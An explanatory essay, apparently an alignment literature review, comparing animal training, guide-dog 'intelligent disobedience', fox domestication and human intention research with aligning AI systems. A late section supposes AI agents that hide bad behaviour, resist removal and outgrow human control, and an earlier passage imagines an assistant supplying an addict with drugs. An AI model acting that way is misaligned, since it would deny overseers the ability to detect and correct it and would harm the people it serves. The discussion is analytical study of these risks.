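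Dayan and colleagues stress that the two influences need not have different goals. Both are directed at food, but the Pavlovian one has only a few actions available, mainly approach and withdrawal. In nature, approaching something that predicts food usually helps an animal get it. Approaching food fails in unusual surroundings. In an experiment by Hershberger, for example, chicks had to run away from food to reach it and could not learn to do so. Wolfgang Köhler found that dogs would run around a fence to reach food on the other side if he released them far from the food, but ran straight at the fence if he released them close to it.

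Habit formation may explain why the pigs' problem took weeks to appear. A goal-directed pig can take into account that tossing the coin will delay its food. Once the task has become a habit, the Pavlovian pull competes directly with cached values, which the pig has stored from past experience. Dayan and colleagues therefore expect instinct to interfere more with habits than with goal-directed actions. They propose testing this by damaging the brain regions that support each kind of behaviour, but did not do so.

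The value of ω was chosen for illustration and not measured in any bird. Lesaint and colleagues developed a successor to the model in which one system plans ahead and the other attaches values to objects, such as a key. This explains why pigeons prefer the harmless key, because food always follows it but follows the other key only when the bird leaves it alone. With a weight of 0.9 on the object-valuing system, simulated pigeons persist like most of those in the 1969 experiment. With a weight of 0.2, they soon stop, like Sanabria's pigeons. Lesaint and colleagues suggest that the two laboratories may have had different kinds of birds. However, they set the parameters by hand to match the general pattern of results and treated the two procedures as identical, so we can't tell from their simulations whether the birds or the procedures made the difference.

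### The Dead Sea salt experiment

In these models, how strongly a cue attracts an animal depends on what has followed that cue. Robinson and Berridge (2013) showed in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational 'Wanting'* that this attraction can also depend on the animal's bodily state, even one it has never been in before.

Researchers trained 12 rats with three metal levers. One lever appeared just before a pump squirted a solution about three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. A second lever appeared before sugar water, and nothing followed the third. The rats didn't have to press anything. They soon approached and nibbled the sugar lever, but they turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

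After at least 50 such pairings, Robinson and Berridge injected the rats with two drugs that mimic a severe lack of sodium. Laboratory food contains plenty of salt, so the rats had never been short of it. The next day the levers appeared again, but no liquid followed. The first time the salt lever came out, the rats approached it, sniffed it and gnawed it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change, so the drugs had not simply made them more active.

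The rats had always found this solution disgusting, so a cached value for the lever should have stayed strongly negative until they tasted the salt in their new state. Later that day, Robinson and Berridge let the rats taste it. They now reacted with pleasure, but this did not make the lever any more attractive. Several days later, once their sodium was back to normal, the lever lost its attraction and became partly repulsive again.

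Planning doesn't fully explain the result either. Unlike rats in a typical devaluation experiment, these rats had never experienced the outcome's new value. Robinson and Berridge point to earlier studies in which rats newly short of sodium had to taste salt again before they would take actions that had produced it. They suggest that a distinctive cue makes the difference, because the brain can recompute the cue's attraction from the memory of a salty taste and the body's current need.

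*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) gives an equation for how the state of a rat's brain changes the pull of a cue. Leaving out later rewards, the pull is *r* + log κ, where *r* is the cue's learned value and κ represents the state of the brain. In the state in which the rat trained, κ is 1 and log κ is 0, so the lever that predicts salt, with a learned value of −2, has a pull of −2. If a need for salt raises κ to 55, log κ is about 4 and the pull becomes +2. But the same change would raise the pull of the lever that predicted nothing from 0 to 4, and the rats ignored that lever. The need for salt must therefore act through the rat's memory of which lever predicts salt, and the equation doesn't describe how.

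### Wanting and liking

Robinson and Berridge call the lever's new attraction "wanting". The term comes from a theory that separates the pull of a reward from the pleasure of consuming it, called "liking". *Dissecting components of reward* (Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge, 2009) adds learning as a third component. "Wanting" in this sense needs no conscious plan or expectation of pleasure. Experimenters measure it by how eagerly an animal approaches a cue or works for a reward. They measure "liking" by the movements of the animal's face and paws. A rat sticks out its tongue and licks its paws at a pleasant taste, and gapes at a nasty one.

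Wanting and liking also depend on different parts of the brain. In *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, Berridge and Robinson (1998) reviewed the evidence and added an experiment on animals depleted of dopamine, a chemical messenger. They concluded that dopamine may be responsible for how attractive a reward is, but not for the pleasure it gives. In a later article, *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction*, they describe the brain systems behind "wanting" as large and robust, and those behind "liking" as smaller and more fragile. In their theory of addiction, drugs make the "wanting" systems overreact to cues, so a person may crave a drug intensely without enjoying it more.

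In the salt experiment, salt-deprived rats approached the lever before they had ever enjoyed the salt, and over 80% of them also showed pleasure reactions to the lever. Both "wanting" and "liking" were therefore separated from past experience. Because the two appeared together, the experiment doesn't show "wanting" without "liking", although it is often given as a first example of it.

Dopamine activity appears to depend on what the body needs. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that the taste of salt normally lowered the activity of rats' dopamine neurons below its resting level. When the rats lacked sodium, the same taste produced larger peaks than sugar did.

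If wanting and liking can diverge, an agent that serves an animal or a person can rank outcomes by either one. An assistant that learns only from what its principal approaches or buys will learn about wanting, so it could supply an addict with more of a drug and count this as success.

### Byrnes on valence and salt-starved rats

In *Valence & Normativity*, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, proposes a theory of how a brain turns such feelings into action. In this theory, one part of the brain produces thoughts, and another gives each thought a single number, its valence. If the thought "I'm going to get up" has positive valence, it stays in mind and the person probably gets up. If its valence is negative, another thought replaces it. The same plan can have a different valence depending on how the person thinks of it. Going to the gym may seem attractive as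 a way to keep a resolution and unattractive as an hour in a cold, noisy room.

Most valences are learned guesses. Byrnes thinks the guess for a thought is roughly a weighted average of the valences of its parts. This doesn't easily explain a thought such as "I'm going to avoid traffic", which is pleasant although traffic is not. Byrnes suggests that people may be picturing the clear road, or that an innate drive sometimes overrides the guess. The second explanation makes the theory hard to test, because any behaviour that doesn't match what was learned could be attributed to an override. The salt experiment is a better test than most because the experimenters switched on the drive themselves.

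Byrnes had discussed that experiment in a 2020 essay, *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats*. Inner alignment is the problem of getting a learned system to have the goals its designer intended. If we treat evolution as the designer, it succeeded here, because the rats sought salt when they needed it although no one had ever rewarded them for doing so. Byrnes suggested that innate circuits detect when the learned part of the brain predicts a salty taste, and then make the thought of it attractive or repulsive depending on whether the body needs salt. If so, a designer might not have to reward every desirable behaviour in advance, because a fixed component could monitor a learned system's predictions and adjust how attractive its plans are.

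This idea is promising, but salt is an easy case. Special receptors on the tongue respond whenever salt is present, which gives the brain a reliable label that it can learn to predict. We have no comparable sensor for whether a person is being treated fairly or told the truth. A designer would need to find those concepts inside the learned system, and the rat experiment doesn't show how to do that.

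### What could play the part of instinct in an AI system?

A language model first learns to predict huge amounts of text, and engineers later reward it for particular behaviour, such as giving helpful answers. The tendencies it acquires in the first stage are perhaps the closest thing it has to instincts. They are older and broader than the behaviour rewarded later, and a familiar context might bring them back, as a rolling capsule did for the chickens.

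The comparison with neural networks is weakest on why the pigeons keep pecking. In the model by Dayan and colleagues, the pull towards the key persists because learning can't change ω or the link between predicting food and pecking. Training can normally change any connection in a neural network, so if pecking kept reducing the network's reward, further training should nearly eliminate it, as in the first equation, where the learner refrained 99.3% of the time.

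Engineers often deliberately preserve some of a model's earlier tendencies by penalising it for moving too far from its original behaviour. With the usual form of penalty, the best trade-off multiplies the original odds of an action by e^(*d*/β), where *d* is the action's advantage in reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model originally refrains 2% of the time, and refraining earns 1 more than pecking. With β = 0.25, the odds of 2 to 98 are multiplied by e^4, or about 55, so the model refrains 53% of the time, much as a pigeon might. But if we double the reward, the model refrains 98% of the time, whereas the Brelands' pigs got worse when food mattered more to them. Success doesn't strengthen the model's original tendency either, because the penalty always measures distance from the same original behaviour.

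A standard language model also has nothing like sodium hunger, a bodily state that changes what an outcome is worth without further training. Some researchers have proposed building in such states. Engineers usually leave a model's connections unchanged between updates, so it would not drift over weeks of work as a pig does. A new kind of request or a very long conversation is more likely to trigger such drift.

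The Brelands concluded that no one can predict or control an animal's behaviour without knowing its instincts, its evolutionary history and its natural surroundings. The equivalent for a language model would be to study its training text and how it behaved before anyone rewarded it. This would probably be less informative than it is for pigs. A pig has only a few ways of getting food, so a trainer who knows them can guess what it will do with the coins, but text contains examples of almost everything people do.

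## In what sense can a trained or bred animal be aligned?

Guide dogs have habits and instincts like other animals, but blind people trust them to decide when it is safe to cross a road. Craigon, Hobson-West and colleagues (2017), in *She's a dog at the end of the day*, interviewed 63 guide dog owners in Britain. One owner twice asked a dog to go forward, and the dog refused because a car was signalling. The owner believed the dog had prevented an accident.

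Obedience is therefore an inadequate definition of alignment for a guide dog. At least five definitions are better, and this dog could meet any of them. They differ in which other dogs count as aligned and in what a trainer would have to check.

### Five definitions and one road

| Definition of alignment | The dog is aligned if | It could still be unsafe if |
|---|---|---|
| Matching utility functions | it ranks outcomes as the handler does | it doesn't notice the car |
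| Acceptable behaviour in situations that occur | it has refused whenever a car was coming | every car so far has been noisy |
| Dispositions that hold when the situation changes | it would also refuse with a quiet car or a new handler | no one thought to test some other change |
| Trying to do what the principal wants | it refuses because the handler wants to cross safely | it misjudges the car's speed |
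| Safe behaviour of dog, handler and surroundings together | the pair cross safely among the drivers they meet | they move to a busier town |

Suppose the handler assigns a utility of 1 to crossing safely now, 0.9 to crossing safely after the car has passed, and −1,000 to a collision. If *p* is the chance of a collision, going now has an expected utility of 1 × (1 − *p*) − 1,000*p*, or 1 − 1,001*p*. Waiting is better whenever *p* is above about 1 in 10,000. A dog that maximised the same function would refuse the order even when a collision was unlikely, as the handler needs it to.

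But real guide dogs don't rank outcomes as their handlers do. Nearly every owner whom Craigon and colleagues interviewed mentioned something that could distract their dog, such as food, scents or other dogs. If alignment required matching utility functions, none of these dogs would be aligned, however well they guided. Wanting the same things can also cause conflict. If a dog and its handler each want to eat the last sausage, they have similar desires, but their utility functions match only if they agree on who should get it.

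We could instead judge the dog by its behaviour in the situations that occur. Trainers can observe this behaviour directly, and the judgement doesn't require a utility function. But a dog that works on one quiet route may never need to refuse an order, so we can learn little from its good record about what it would do in traffic. Even a record of successful refusals is weak evidence about rare failures. A dog that wrongly obeys 6% of the orders it should refuse still has about a 5% chance of passing 50 tests in a row.

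A definition in terms of dispositions covers what the dog would do in situations it hasn't met, including whether it would still refuse to step into the road if the car were electric and almost silent, or if the handler repeated the order impatiently. It is hard to decide which changes matter. A dog that refuses in all weathers might still step into the road for a sausage, and probably no dog would behave well under every possible temptation.

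A handler who orders a guide dog forward as a car approaches still wants to reach the shops safely, so a dog that was trying to do what the handler wanted would refuse. Defining alignment as trying to do what the handler wants separates motive from skill. If the dog tries to keep the handler safe but misjudges the car's speed, it is aligned but not competent. If it refuses only because cars frighten it, it isn't aligned in this sense, although the handler is just as safe.

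Finally, we can apply the word "aligned" to the dog, the handler and their surroundings together. *Wayfinding with Impaired Vision* reports that handlers have to give up some control to the dog, which some find harder than others. Even the best training can fail if the handler drags a refusing dog into the road. Several studies of guide dogs also describe passers-by who distract a working dog, and one owner in Craigon and colleagues' study considered people who patted the dog a bigger problem than the dog itself. This definition is the closest to what the handler ultimately cares about, but it can make a bad dog appear safe, for example if drivers always brake in time when it walks out in front of them.

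### How a guide dog learns to refuse

The Seeing Eye, the first guide dog school in the United States, called a dog's refusal of a dangerous order "intelligent disobedience". Pemberton (2019), in *Cocreating guide dog partnerships*, draws on lectures by the school's head trainer, Jack Humphrey, to describe how the school taught it in the 1930s. A well-known method at the time for training German shepherds, the school's first breed, used fear to produce unconditional obedience. Such obedience would be dangerous in a guide dog, because its handler can't see what is coming.

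Intelligent disobedience also requires the dog to leave the choice of destination to the handler and to disobey an order only when following it would be dangerous. The owners in Craigon and colleagues' study valued dogs that ignored unsafe commands, but some complained of overconfident dogs that decided for themselves where to go.

At The Seeing Eye, an instructor spent the first week playing with the dog, feeding it and grooming it once it tolerated his touch, so that it would see him as a friend. He then rewarded good decisions with his voice and hands. He could correct mistakes with a harsh tone, but after each correction he had to give the dog an easy exercise so it could earn praise. Humphrey wanted instructors to give even commands gently. He thought the dog would then take "forward" as a request to carry out if the way was safe.

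The instructors could see, and sighted people tend to slow down slightly before a kerb. A dog can learn to stop whenever the person slows down, which in training looks the same as stopping at kerbs. But a blind handler who doesn't know the kerb is there keeps walking, so the dog does too, and the handler falls.

To prevent this, instructors wore blindfolds for the first month of their own training and afterwards had to move as if they were still blindfolded. If the dog failed to stop at a kerb, the instructor had to stumble over it. If the dog led him too close to a pedestrian, he had to walk into the pedestrian without turning his shoulder, since the dog might otherwise respond to the movement of the harness and ignore the obstacle. He also had to wait for the dog to move after saying "forward". Humphrey considered a dog unsafe if it waited for the person to start, because a blind person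 can't tell when starting is safe.

These rules make most sense if the school wanted the dog to have a disposition that persists when the situation changes. Getting the dog to perform acceptably with a sighted instructor would have been easier, but of little use to a blind handler. The school also had to transfer the dog's cooperation from the instructor to the new handler. During the month in which the dog and the new handler trained together, the instructor was not to touch the dog or speak to it, because it might then go on working for him.

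Humphrey's lectures describe how instructors were supposed to work, but not how often the method succeeded. Modern guide dogs sometimes fail in traffic. Some owners in Craigon and colleagues' study said their dogs were unpredictable there, which they put down to fear, distraction or being close to home.

### Good behaviour and good reasons

A dog that reliably refuses to walk in front of cars may be protecting its handler, protecting itself or repeating behaviour that once earned praise. Philosophers disagree about whether animals can act for morally good reasons or can only behave well.

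On a view derived from Immanuel Kant, agents deserve moral credit only if they understand their actions as right. A shopkeeper who gives correct change does the right thing, but deserves credit only for doing it because it is right, not because cheating would be bad for business. If animals have no concept of moral rightness, they can never deserve this credit.

Borchert and Dewey, in *In Praise of Animals*, reject this condition because it gives the wrong result for some people. Their main example, taken from the philosopher Nomy Arpaly, is Huckleberry Finn, who believes he ought to turn in his friend Jim, a runaway slave, but doesn't. Huck thinks he is acting wrongly, so he can't be acting from a belief that his action is right. He still seems to deserve credit, because he is responding to Jim's humanity and their friendship, which are what make the action right.

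On this account, an agent deserves credit for a right action when it acts for the reasons that make the action right, even if it doesn't recognise them as moral reasons. Borchert and Dewey conclude that some animals deserve such credit, citing Scarlett, a cat who was badly burned while rescuing her five kittens from a fire. A guide dog would deserve credit if it refused to cross because a car would hit its handler, but not if it refused only to get a pat.

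It is hard to know which reason moved the dog. Borchert and Dewey argue that when a charitable explanation and a more sceptical one both fit the evidence, we should prefer the charitable one. They add that appeals to reasons can explain any behaviour, even instinct. This makes such explanations less useful for alignment, though it may be acceptable when we are deciding whom to praise. An account that can fit whatever an animal does is no help in predicting what it will do next, and the utility function of a robot that only twitches has the same problem.

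The possible motives lead to different predictions in some situations. A gap between two pedestrians may be wide enough for a dog but too narrow for a dog and a person. A dog that cares only about its own safety would go through, while one that protects its handler would go round. The Seeing Eye's instructors walked into pedestrians, which gave their dogs a reason to allow for the person's width. However, a dog that goes round may only have learned that collisions lead to a harsh "Pfui". A dog that cared about its handler should also cope better with dangers that no trainer had anticipated, so its motive matters in practice, even to someone with no interest in praising it.

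A dog may also refuse a command for reasons unrelated to the handler's safety. *PTSD assistance dogs*, a paper on dogs that help people with post-traumatic stress disorder, points out that dogs disobey, slow down or take unauthorised breaks when they are ill or the weather is too hot. Such a refusal may be reasonable from the dog's point of view, but it isn't the intelligent disobedience that a handler relies on.

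### How many dogs qualify

Guide dogs are a highly selected group. According to *Using the incidence and impact of behavioural conditions in guide dogs*, the British charity Guide Dogs breeds most of its own dogs and places each puppy with a volunteer from 8 weeks to 12 to 14 months of age. The dog then learns basic guiding, starts advanced training at about 18 months and begins to work with its future owner at about 20 months.

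Harvey, Craigon and colleagues (2017), in *An evidence-based decision assistance model for predicting training outcome*, followed 1,401 dogs in this programme. Of these, 816 (58%) qualified as guide dogs. The charity withdrew 384 (27%) because of their behaviour and 103 because of their health, and it kept 74 for breeding. The remaining 24 died, moved to other organisations or had problems with both health and behaviour.

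Success rates elsewhere appear lower. *Predicting guide dog career success using machine learning and large language models* (Solomon, Shamis and colleagues, 2026) reports that 314 of 990 dogs at a centre in Israel (32%) became guide dogs or breeding animals. It also cites research in which 50% to 70% of candidates for various working-dog programmes failed to qualify. But the British and Israeli figures aren't directly comparable, because the Israeli study counted breeding dogs as successes and dogs that went on to other kinds of assistance work as failures.

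Problems also appear after a dog qualifies. *A New Metric for Quantifying the Relative Impact of Risk Factors* reports that about 70% of qualified British guide dogs work until retirement, while the charity withdraws 16% for behaviour and 14% for health. If the 70% rate applied to the dogs Harvey and colleagues followed, about 41 of every 100 would guide someone until retirement. *An Investigation of the Complexities of Successful and Unsuccessful Guide Dog Matching* (Lloyd, Budge and colleagues, 2016) covers 118 pairings of dogs with handlers in New Zealand. Handlers returned 43 of the dogs early, 26 of them because of behaviour.

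Unsuitable dogs are hard to identify in advance. Harvey and colleagues had supervisors answer 39 questions about each dog at 5, 8 and 12 months of age. The answers were related to later success, but the cut-off scores chosen as an early warning identified only 8.4% of the dogs that the charity later withdrew for behaviour. The charity had to train the rest to find out that they were unsuitable. The good conduct of working guide dogs therefore depends partly on the charity's willingness to remove more than a quarter of its candidates for bad behaviour.

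### Breeding tame foxes

The best-known attempt to produce a friendly animal by breeding alone began in 1959, when the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev set out to domesticate the silver fox. Trut, who ran the experiment for decades, explains in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999) that Belyaev thought tameness mattered most to how well an animal adapted to life among people.

Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, describe how Belyaev started with 30 male and 100 female foxes from Soviet fur farms. An experimenter put a hand into each fox's cage, and Belyaev bred from those that reacted less fearfully. *Human Social Evolution* reports that about the tamest 10% of each generation became parents.

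Within about ten generations, foxes in the selected line were seeking human attention. The experimenters called the friendliest ones "elite". In Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*, Trut recalls that 2% of the sixth generation were elite and says the share was later about 70%. She also describes a visiting army general who was soon stroking an elite fox's head, so the foxes' friendliness extended beyond their keepers.

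Selection seems to have reduced the foxes' fear as well as changing their behaviour. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* describes a comparison between ordinary Finnish farm foxes and the offspring of foxes from a line bred for tameness for more than 30 generations. The selected foxes were more willing to take food from a person's hand. They also had less cortisol, a stress hormone, in their blood before and after they were caught and restrained. The groups were small, with 12 to 19 selected foxes and 9 or 10 ordinary ones.

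The foxes that Belyaev bred for tameness came from a population that farmers in eastern Canada had bred in captivity since the late 1800s. A fur promoter sent 65 pairs from there to Russia in 1928, and a 1922 photograph shows him holding one of his farm foxes in his arms. The Canadian farmers had already bred for unusual coats, and some of their foxes had floppy ears. Lord and colleagues use this history to dispute the popular story that Belyaev turned wild animals into pets and that selecting for tameness also gave them floppy ears, curly tails and patchy coats.

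Some of these features did become more common in Belyaev's selected line. About 12% of the selected foxes had white patches and 9% had curled tails, compared with 1% of the unselected foxes in each case. Ears that stayed floppy for longer than usual were barely more common in the selected foxes (0.23%) than in the unselected ones (0.17%). Lord and colleagues argue that chance could produce even large differences in populations descended from so few animals. They also found no data on whether the tamest individual foxes were the ones with these features. *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, a published reply, accepts that they raise valid points about the foxes' origins but considers their criteria for a domestication trait too strict.

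Lord and colleagues don't deny that selection made the foxes tamer or that the difference is heritable. Their criticism limits what we can conclude about breeding as a way to align animals, because Belyaev amplified a tendency already present in foxes whose ancestors had lived on farms for decades. When he tried the same with wild river otters, few bred in captivity and the experiment ended. Ten generations of selection may therefore be enough for a promising population, but not for every kind of animal.

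Taming an animal also doesn't make it want what its owner wants. Most of the definitions of tameness that *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* collects refer to reduced fear and aggression. Belyaev selected foxes by how they reacted to people, and bred foxes that react well to them. Tameness makes an animal easier to live with and perhaps to train, but a tame fox might still follow its owner into traffic, because tameness gives it no reason to stop at a kerb.

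### Four levers

People have four main ways to get acceptable behaviour from an animal: choosing a suitable species, breeding from suitable individuals, training each animal and controlling its surroundings. Guide dog schools do all four. They use dogs rather than foxes, breed from selected parents and spend months on training. Owners often manage any remaining problems by controlling the dog's surroundings. One owner in Craigon and colleagues' study, whose dog stole food, made sure it had no opportunity to do so.

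Controlling an animal's surroundings can work where training fails. Instinctive drift made the Brelands' chickens pound the capsules they were supposed to deliver. If pulling the loop had released each capsule directly to the customer, outside the cage and out of the chickens' reach, the customers would have got their capsules without any change to the chickens' instincts.

The disadvantage is that the chicken's disposition hasn't changed. Without the cage, it would probably start pounding again, whereas a tame fox stays tame when someone opens the door. Breeding has a more lasting effect, but it takes generations and works only with the variation available. A good cage is as effective as a good character if we define alignment as acceptable behaviour in the situations that occur, but it contributes nothing if we define alignment by dispositions.

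### Bounded alignment

*Bounded Alignment* (Minai, 2025) proposes that we should expect no more of artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as those of people or animals) than of well-behaved people and trained animals. An agent has bounded alignment if almost everyone who deals with it or is affected by it finds its behaviour acceptable almost all the time, even if that behaviour isn't the best possible. The name is modelled on bounded rationality, the idea that real decision-makers have limited time and knowledge and so settle for options that are good enough.

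Minai thinks perfect alignment is impossible in principle for a generally intelligent agent. He distinguishes safety attributes, such as obedience, honesty and transparency, from performance attributes, such as autonomy, creativity and lifelong learning. Without the performance attributes, a robot that looked after people in a nursing home would need constant instruction and would fail in unexpected situations. But an agent that can make its own plans can also deceive and disobey, and continual learning could erase the good behaviour it started with. Minai therefore expects any useful agent to give up some safety for performance.

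Guide dogs support part of this argument. A dog that can overrule its handler when a car is coming can also do so when it smells food, and no school has found a way to guarantee that it will do only the first. But guide dogs also show that safety and performance need not conflict. Refusing to walk in front of a car takes skill and independence, and it makes the handler safer. Obedience, which Minai lists as a safety attribute, would be fatal here. Breeding and training can also make a dog less likely to disobey at the wrong moment without removing its ability to disobey.

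As defined, bounded alignment is close to behaving acceptably in the situations that occur, with some allowance for mistakes. Minai also hopes that an agent will acquire values so deeply that it finds violating them intolerable. He accepts that even these values may fail under stress or bad influences, as they can in people.

How much an allowance for occasional failures matters depends on how often the agent acts. Suppose a guide dog makes 20 crossings a day and behaves acceptably on 99.99% of them, wrongly obeying an order once in 10,000. It will make this mistake about once in 500 days, and often no car will be close enough to hit anyone. An AI system with the same failure rate that made 100 million decisions a day would fail 10,000 times a day.

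### What if the animal had the upper hand?

We can tolerate imperfect guide dogs partly because the harm a dog can do is limited. Even a guide dog's worst mistake in traffic is likely to kill no more than a few people. A highly capable AI system might control money, weapons or other machines, so a single failure could do far more damage. Its failures might also coincide, as those of guide dogs rarely do, because a million copies of one AI model could all have the same flaw and meet the situation that triggers it on the same day.

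A more serious worry is that tameness may last only while people have power over the animal. People decided which foxes would breed. Guide Dogs could withdraw 384 dogs because none of them could prevent it, and the owner of the food thief could put the food away. All of these methods require people to notice bad behaviour, survive it and remove the animal or change its surroundings. They would stop working on an agent that could hide bad behaviour or resist removal. No one knows how a tame fox would treat people if it had power over them, because no fox has been in that position.

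A dog can have power over a person and use it well, so weakness alone doesn't explain its good behaviour. A German shepherd could seriously injure its handler at any time. A guide dog's handler can't see an approaching car, so the handler's safety depends on the dog's disposition. The dog shares the risk, since a car that hits the handler may well hit the dog too, whereas an AI system that advises someone when to cross need not. The worry that good behaviour depends on weakness is more convincing when applied to how people obtain and maintain such dispositions, because they test many dogs and reject those that fail.

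Minai largely accepts that people will not have this kind of control. He expects future agents to act independently and keep changing, and he thinks human testing won't keep them in line and kill switches will be futile. If they become much more intelligent than us, he writes, we may be no more able to constrain their attitudes than chimpanzees are to constrain ours. This weakens his comparison with trained animals. When people train a dog, the more intelligent party chooses and enforces the standard, but people would be the less intelligent party with a superintelligent AI.

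Bounded alignment therefore looks reasonable for agents whose mistakes are small and reversible, but not for agents that could do great harm. Guide dog owners already apply stricter standards when the stakes are higher. In a study by Craigon and colleagues, one owner forgave a dog that stole socks, but owners lost confidence in dogs that behaved inconsistently in traffic. We could extend this principle by requiring a failure to be a thousand times rarer if it would do a thousand times as much harm.

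Such a standard becomes harder to verify as the tolerated failure rate falls. To be 95% confident that an agent fails less than once in 50 trials, we need about 150 trials without a failure. For less than once in a million, we need about three million. The trials must also resemble the situations that matter, and we can't safely test an agent in a situation where no one could stop it.

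## How do people keep to their aims without maximising anything?

People can tell a researcher in advance what they intend to do, so psychologists can measure how often people act on their aims and look for what helps them succeed. Much of what helps has little to do with working out which action is best.

### The gap between intention and behaviour

*Implementation intentions* (Prestwich and colleagues, 2015) describes a review by the psychologist Paschal Sheeran of 422 studies covering 82,107 people. The researchers asked people what they intended to do and later recorded what they did. On average, intentions accounted for 28% of the variation in behaviour. This is a strong relationship by the standards of psychology, but it doesn't show that intentions cause behaviour. Someone who already runs every morning will both intend to run and do so.

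To test whether intentions cause behaviour, experimenters have to strengthen some people's intentions and see whether those people then behave differently from others. Webb and Sheeran combined 47 such experiments in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006). They measured effects by *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. The experiments strengthened intentions by *d* = 0.66 but changed behaviour by only *d* = 0.36. If both follow a bell curve, the average treated person had a stronger intention than about 75% of untreated people and did more of the intended behaviour than about 64%. With no effect, both figures would be 50%. McDermott (2016) contrasts this result with a later analysis by Rhodes and Dickau, who found a weaker link in experiments on physical activity.

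In *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, Sheeran and Webb (2016) attribute most of the gap to people who intend to act and then don't. Some forget. In one experiment, 8% of healthy young adults forgot an intended action after five seconds, and 24% forgot when they had to divide their attention. Others miss a brief opportunity, avoid checking their progress or give in to temptation. Forgetting is compatible with maximising expected utility, since a maximiser can have a poor memory. Giving in to temptation is harder to reconcile with maximising when the person remembers the intention and has learned nothing new.

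The best sign that someone will act on an intention is that it stays the same over time. According to Sheeran and Webb, this stability predicts action better than how sure people say they are.

### Popcorn and moving house

Experimenters have mostly failed to create habits in people in the laboratory, but people already have habits formed over years. In 2011 the psychologists David Neal, Wendy Wood and their colleagues gave cinema-goers either fresh or week-old popcorn. People who habitually ate popcorn at the cinema ate as much of the stale popcorn as of the fresh, largely regardless of how much they liked it. People without the habit ate less when it was stale.

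This is an outcome devaluation test, and in one respect it is stricter than the test with rats, because people tasted the bad popcorn as they ate. The experimenters did not choose who had the habit, so the habitual eaters might have been less fussy, but fussiness shouldn't depend on the room, and in a meeting room even habitual eaters ate less popcorn if it was stale. They also ate less stale popcorn than fresh in the cinema when they used the hand they didn't normally eat with.

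Wood and other colleagues had earlier followed students who moved to a new university, asking how often they exercised, read a newspaper and watched television. Habits tended to survive the move if students still did these things in similar circumstances. Where the circumstances changed, their behaviour depended more on their intentions.

Moving house can therefore end habits people value as well as ones they dislike. A woman who runs every morning in the park opposite her flat may stop when she moves, though she cares about her health as much as before. Anyone who had watched her run for years might have put it down to her concern for her health and not noticed how much the habit depended on the park.

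Sheeran and Webb report that practice first strengthens and then weakens the link between intention and behaviour. Some experience makes an intention more stable, so people are more likely to act on it. With much more experience, familiar surroundings begin to trigger the action regardless of what the person intends.

### If-then plans

People can also use cues deliberately. A goal intention has the form "I intend to exercise more". An implementation intention adds when and how, as in "if I finish work on a Tuesday, then I will go straight to the gym". Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011) explain that the plan strongly links a situation to a response, so the situation itself triggers the action. The person no longer has to remember the goal and decide what to do about it. This is rather like forming a habit in a single step, except that the person chooses the cue and the action to serve a current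 goal.

In *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement*, Gollwitzer and Sheeran combined 94 tests of such plans and found an average effect on reaching goals of *d* = 0.65. This is larger than the effect of strengthening people's intentions, though the plan is usually only a sentence long. Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer (2025) later analysed 642 tests in *The when and how of planning* and found effects from 0.27 to 0.66, depending on the kind of outcome. Plans worked better if they had an explicit if-then form, if people rehearsed them and if people strongly wanted to reach the goal.

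However, a large experiment at an American gym in 2016 found no evidence that planning visits made people go more often. The researchers asked 438 members to choose the days and times of their visits over the next two weeks, and asked 439 others to record their visits over the previous two weeks. The planners then came 2.3 times on average and the others 2.6 times. The result was precise enough to make an increase of more than 2% unlikely. The planners had taken the task seriously, since they were more than twice as likely to come on a day they had planned as on another day. They seem to have planned visits they would have made anyway.

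The gym's form asked only for dates and times, so it may have lacked the if-then link that makes plans effective. People also have many chances to exercise, so someone who misses Tuesday can go on Wednesday. In a study of flu vaccination, planning helped at workplaces that offered the vaccine on a single day but not at those that offered it on several. If-then plans therefore look useful for actions that people might forget or put off until too late, but less reliable for changing a routine.

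Such plans can also cause mistakes in situations that the planner did not have in mind. In *More than planned*, Bieleke and colleagues (2018) had people plan a response to a particular situation in an object classification task. The plan made people better at giving this response in that situation and in similar ones. But when a similar situation required a different response, people with the plan did worse.

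### When the smaller reward overtakes the larger

Habits and plans help people who still want what they wanted before. Sometimes a person's preference itself changes for a while, because a tempting alternative is close. The psychiatrist George Ainslie explains this by the way rewards lose value with delay. In *Picoeconomics*, a summary of his theory, he describes the power of a reward to influence choice as inversely proportional to its delay, so that plotting one against the other gives a hyperbola. A common formula is

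value = *A* / (1 + *kD*)

where *A* is the value of the reward if it came immediately, *D* is the delay and *k* is how steeply the person discounts.

Suppose a student can either go to a party on Friday evening, which is worth 50, or study and do better in an exam on Monday, which is worth 100. If *k* is 1 per day, the two values change as follows.

| When the student chooses | Value of the party | Value of the better exam result |
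|---|---|---|
| 10 days before the party | 50/11 = 4.5 | 100/14 = 7.1 |
| 2 days before | 50/3 = 16.7 | 100/6 = 16.7 |
| 1 day before | 50/2 = 25 | 100/5 = 20 |
| As the party starts | 50/1 = 50 | 100/4 = 25 |

Until Wednesday, the student intends to study, but from then on prefers the party, despite learning nothing new about either. This happens because the discount curve is steepest at short delays. When the party goes from two days away to immediate, its value triples, while the value of the later exam result rises by only half.

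The economist Robert Strotz had pointed out that only an exponential curve, in which a reward loses the same fraction of its value with each day of delay, avoids such reversals. If the student discounted by 10% a day, the exam result would be worth 100 × 0.9³ / 50 ≈ 1.46 times as much as the party, however close the party was. With a hyperbolic curve, the student may still choose whatever has the highest discounted value at each moment. But no fixed ranking of the party and the exam result predicts the student's choices throughout the week, so the student does not maximise one utility function over these outcomes.

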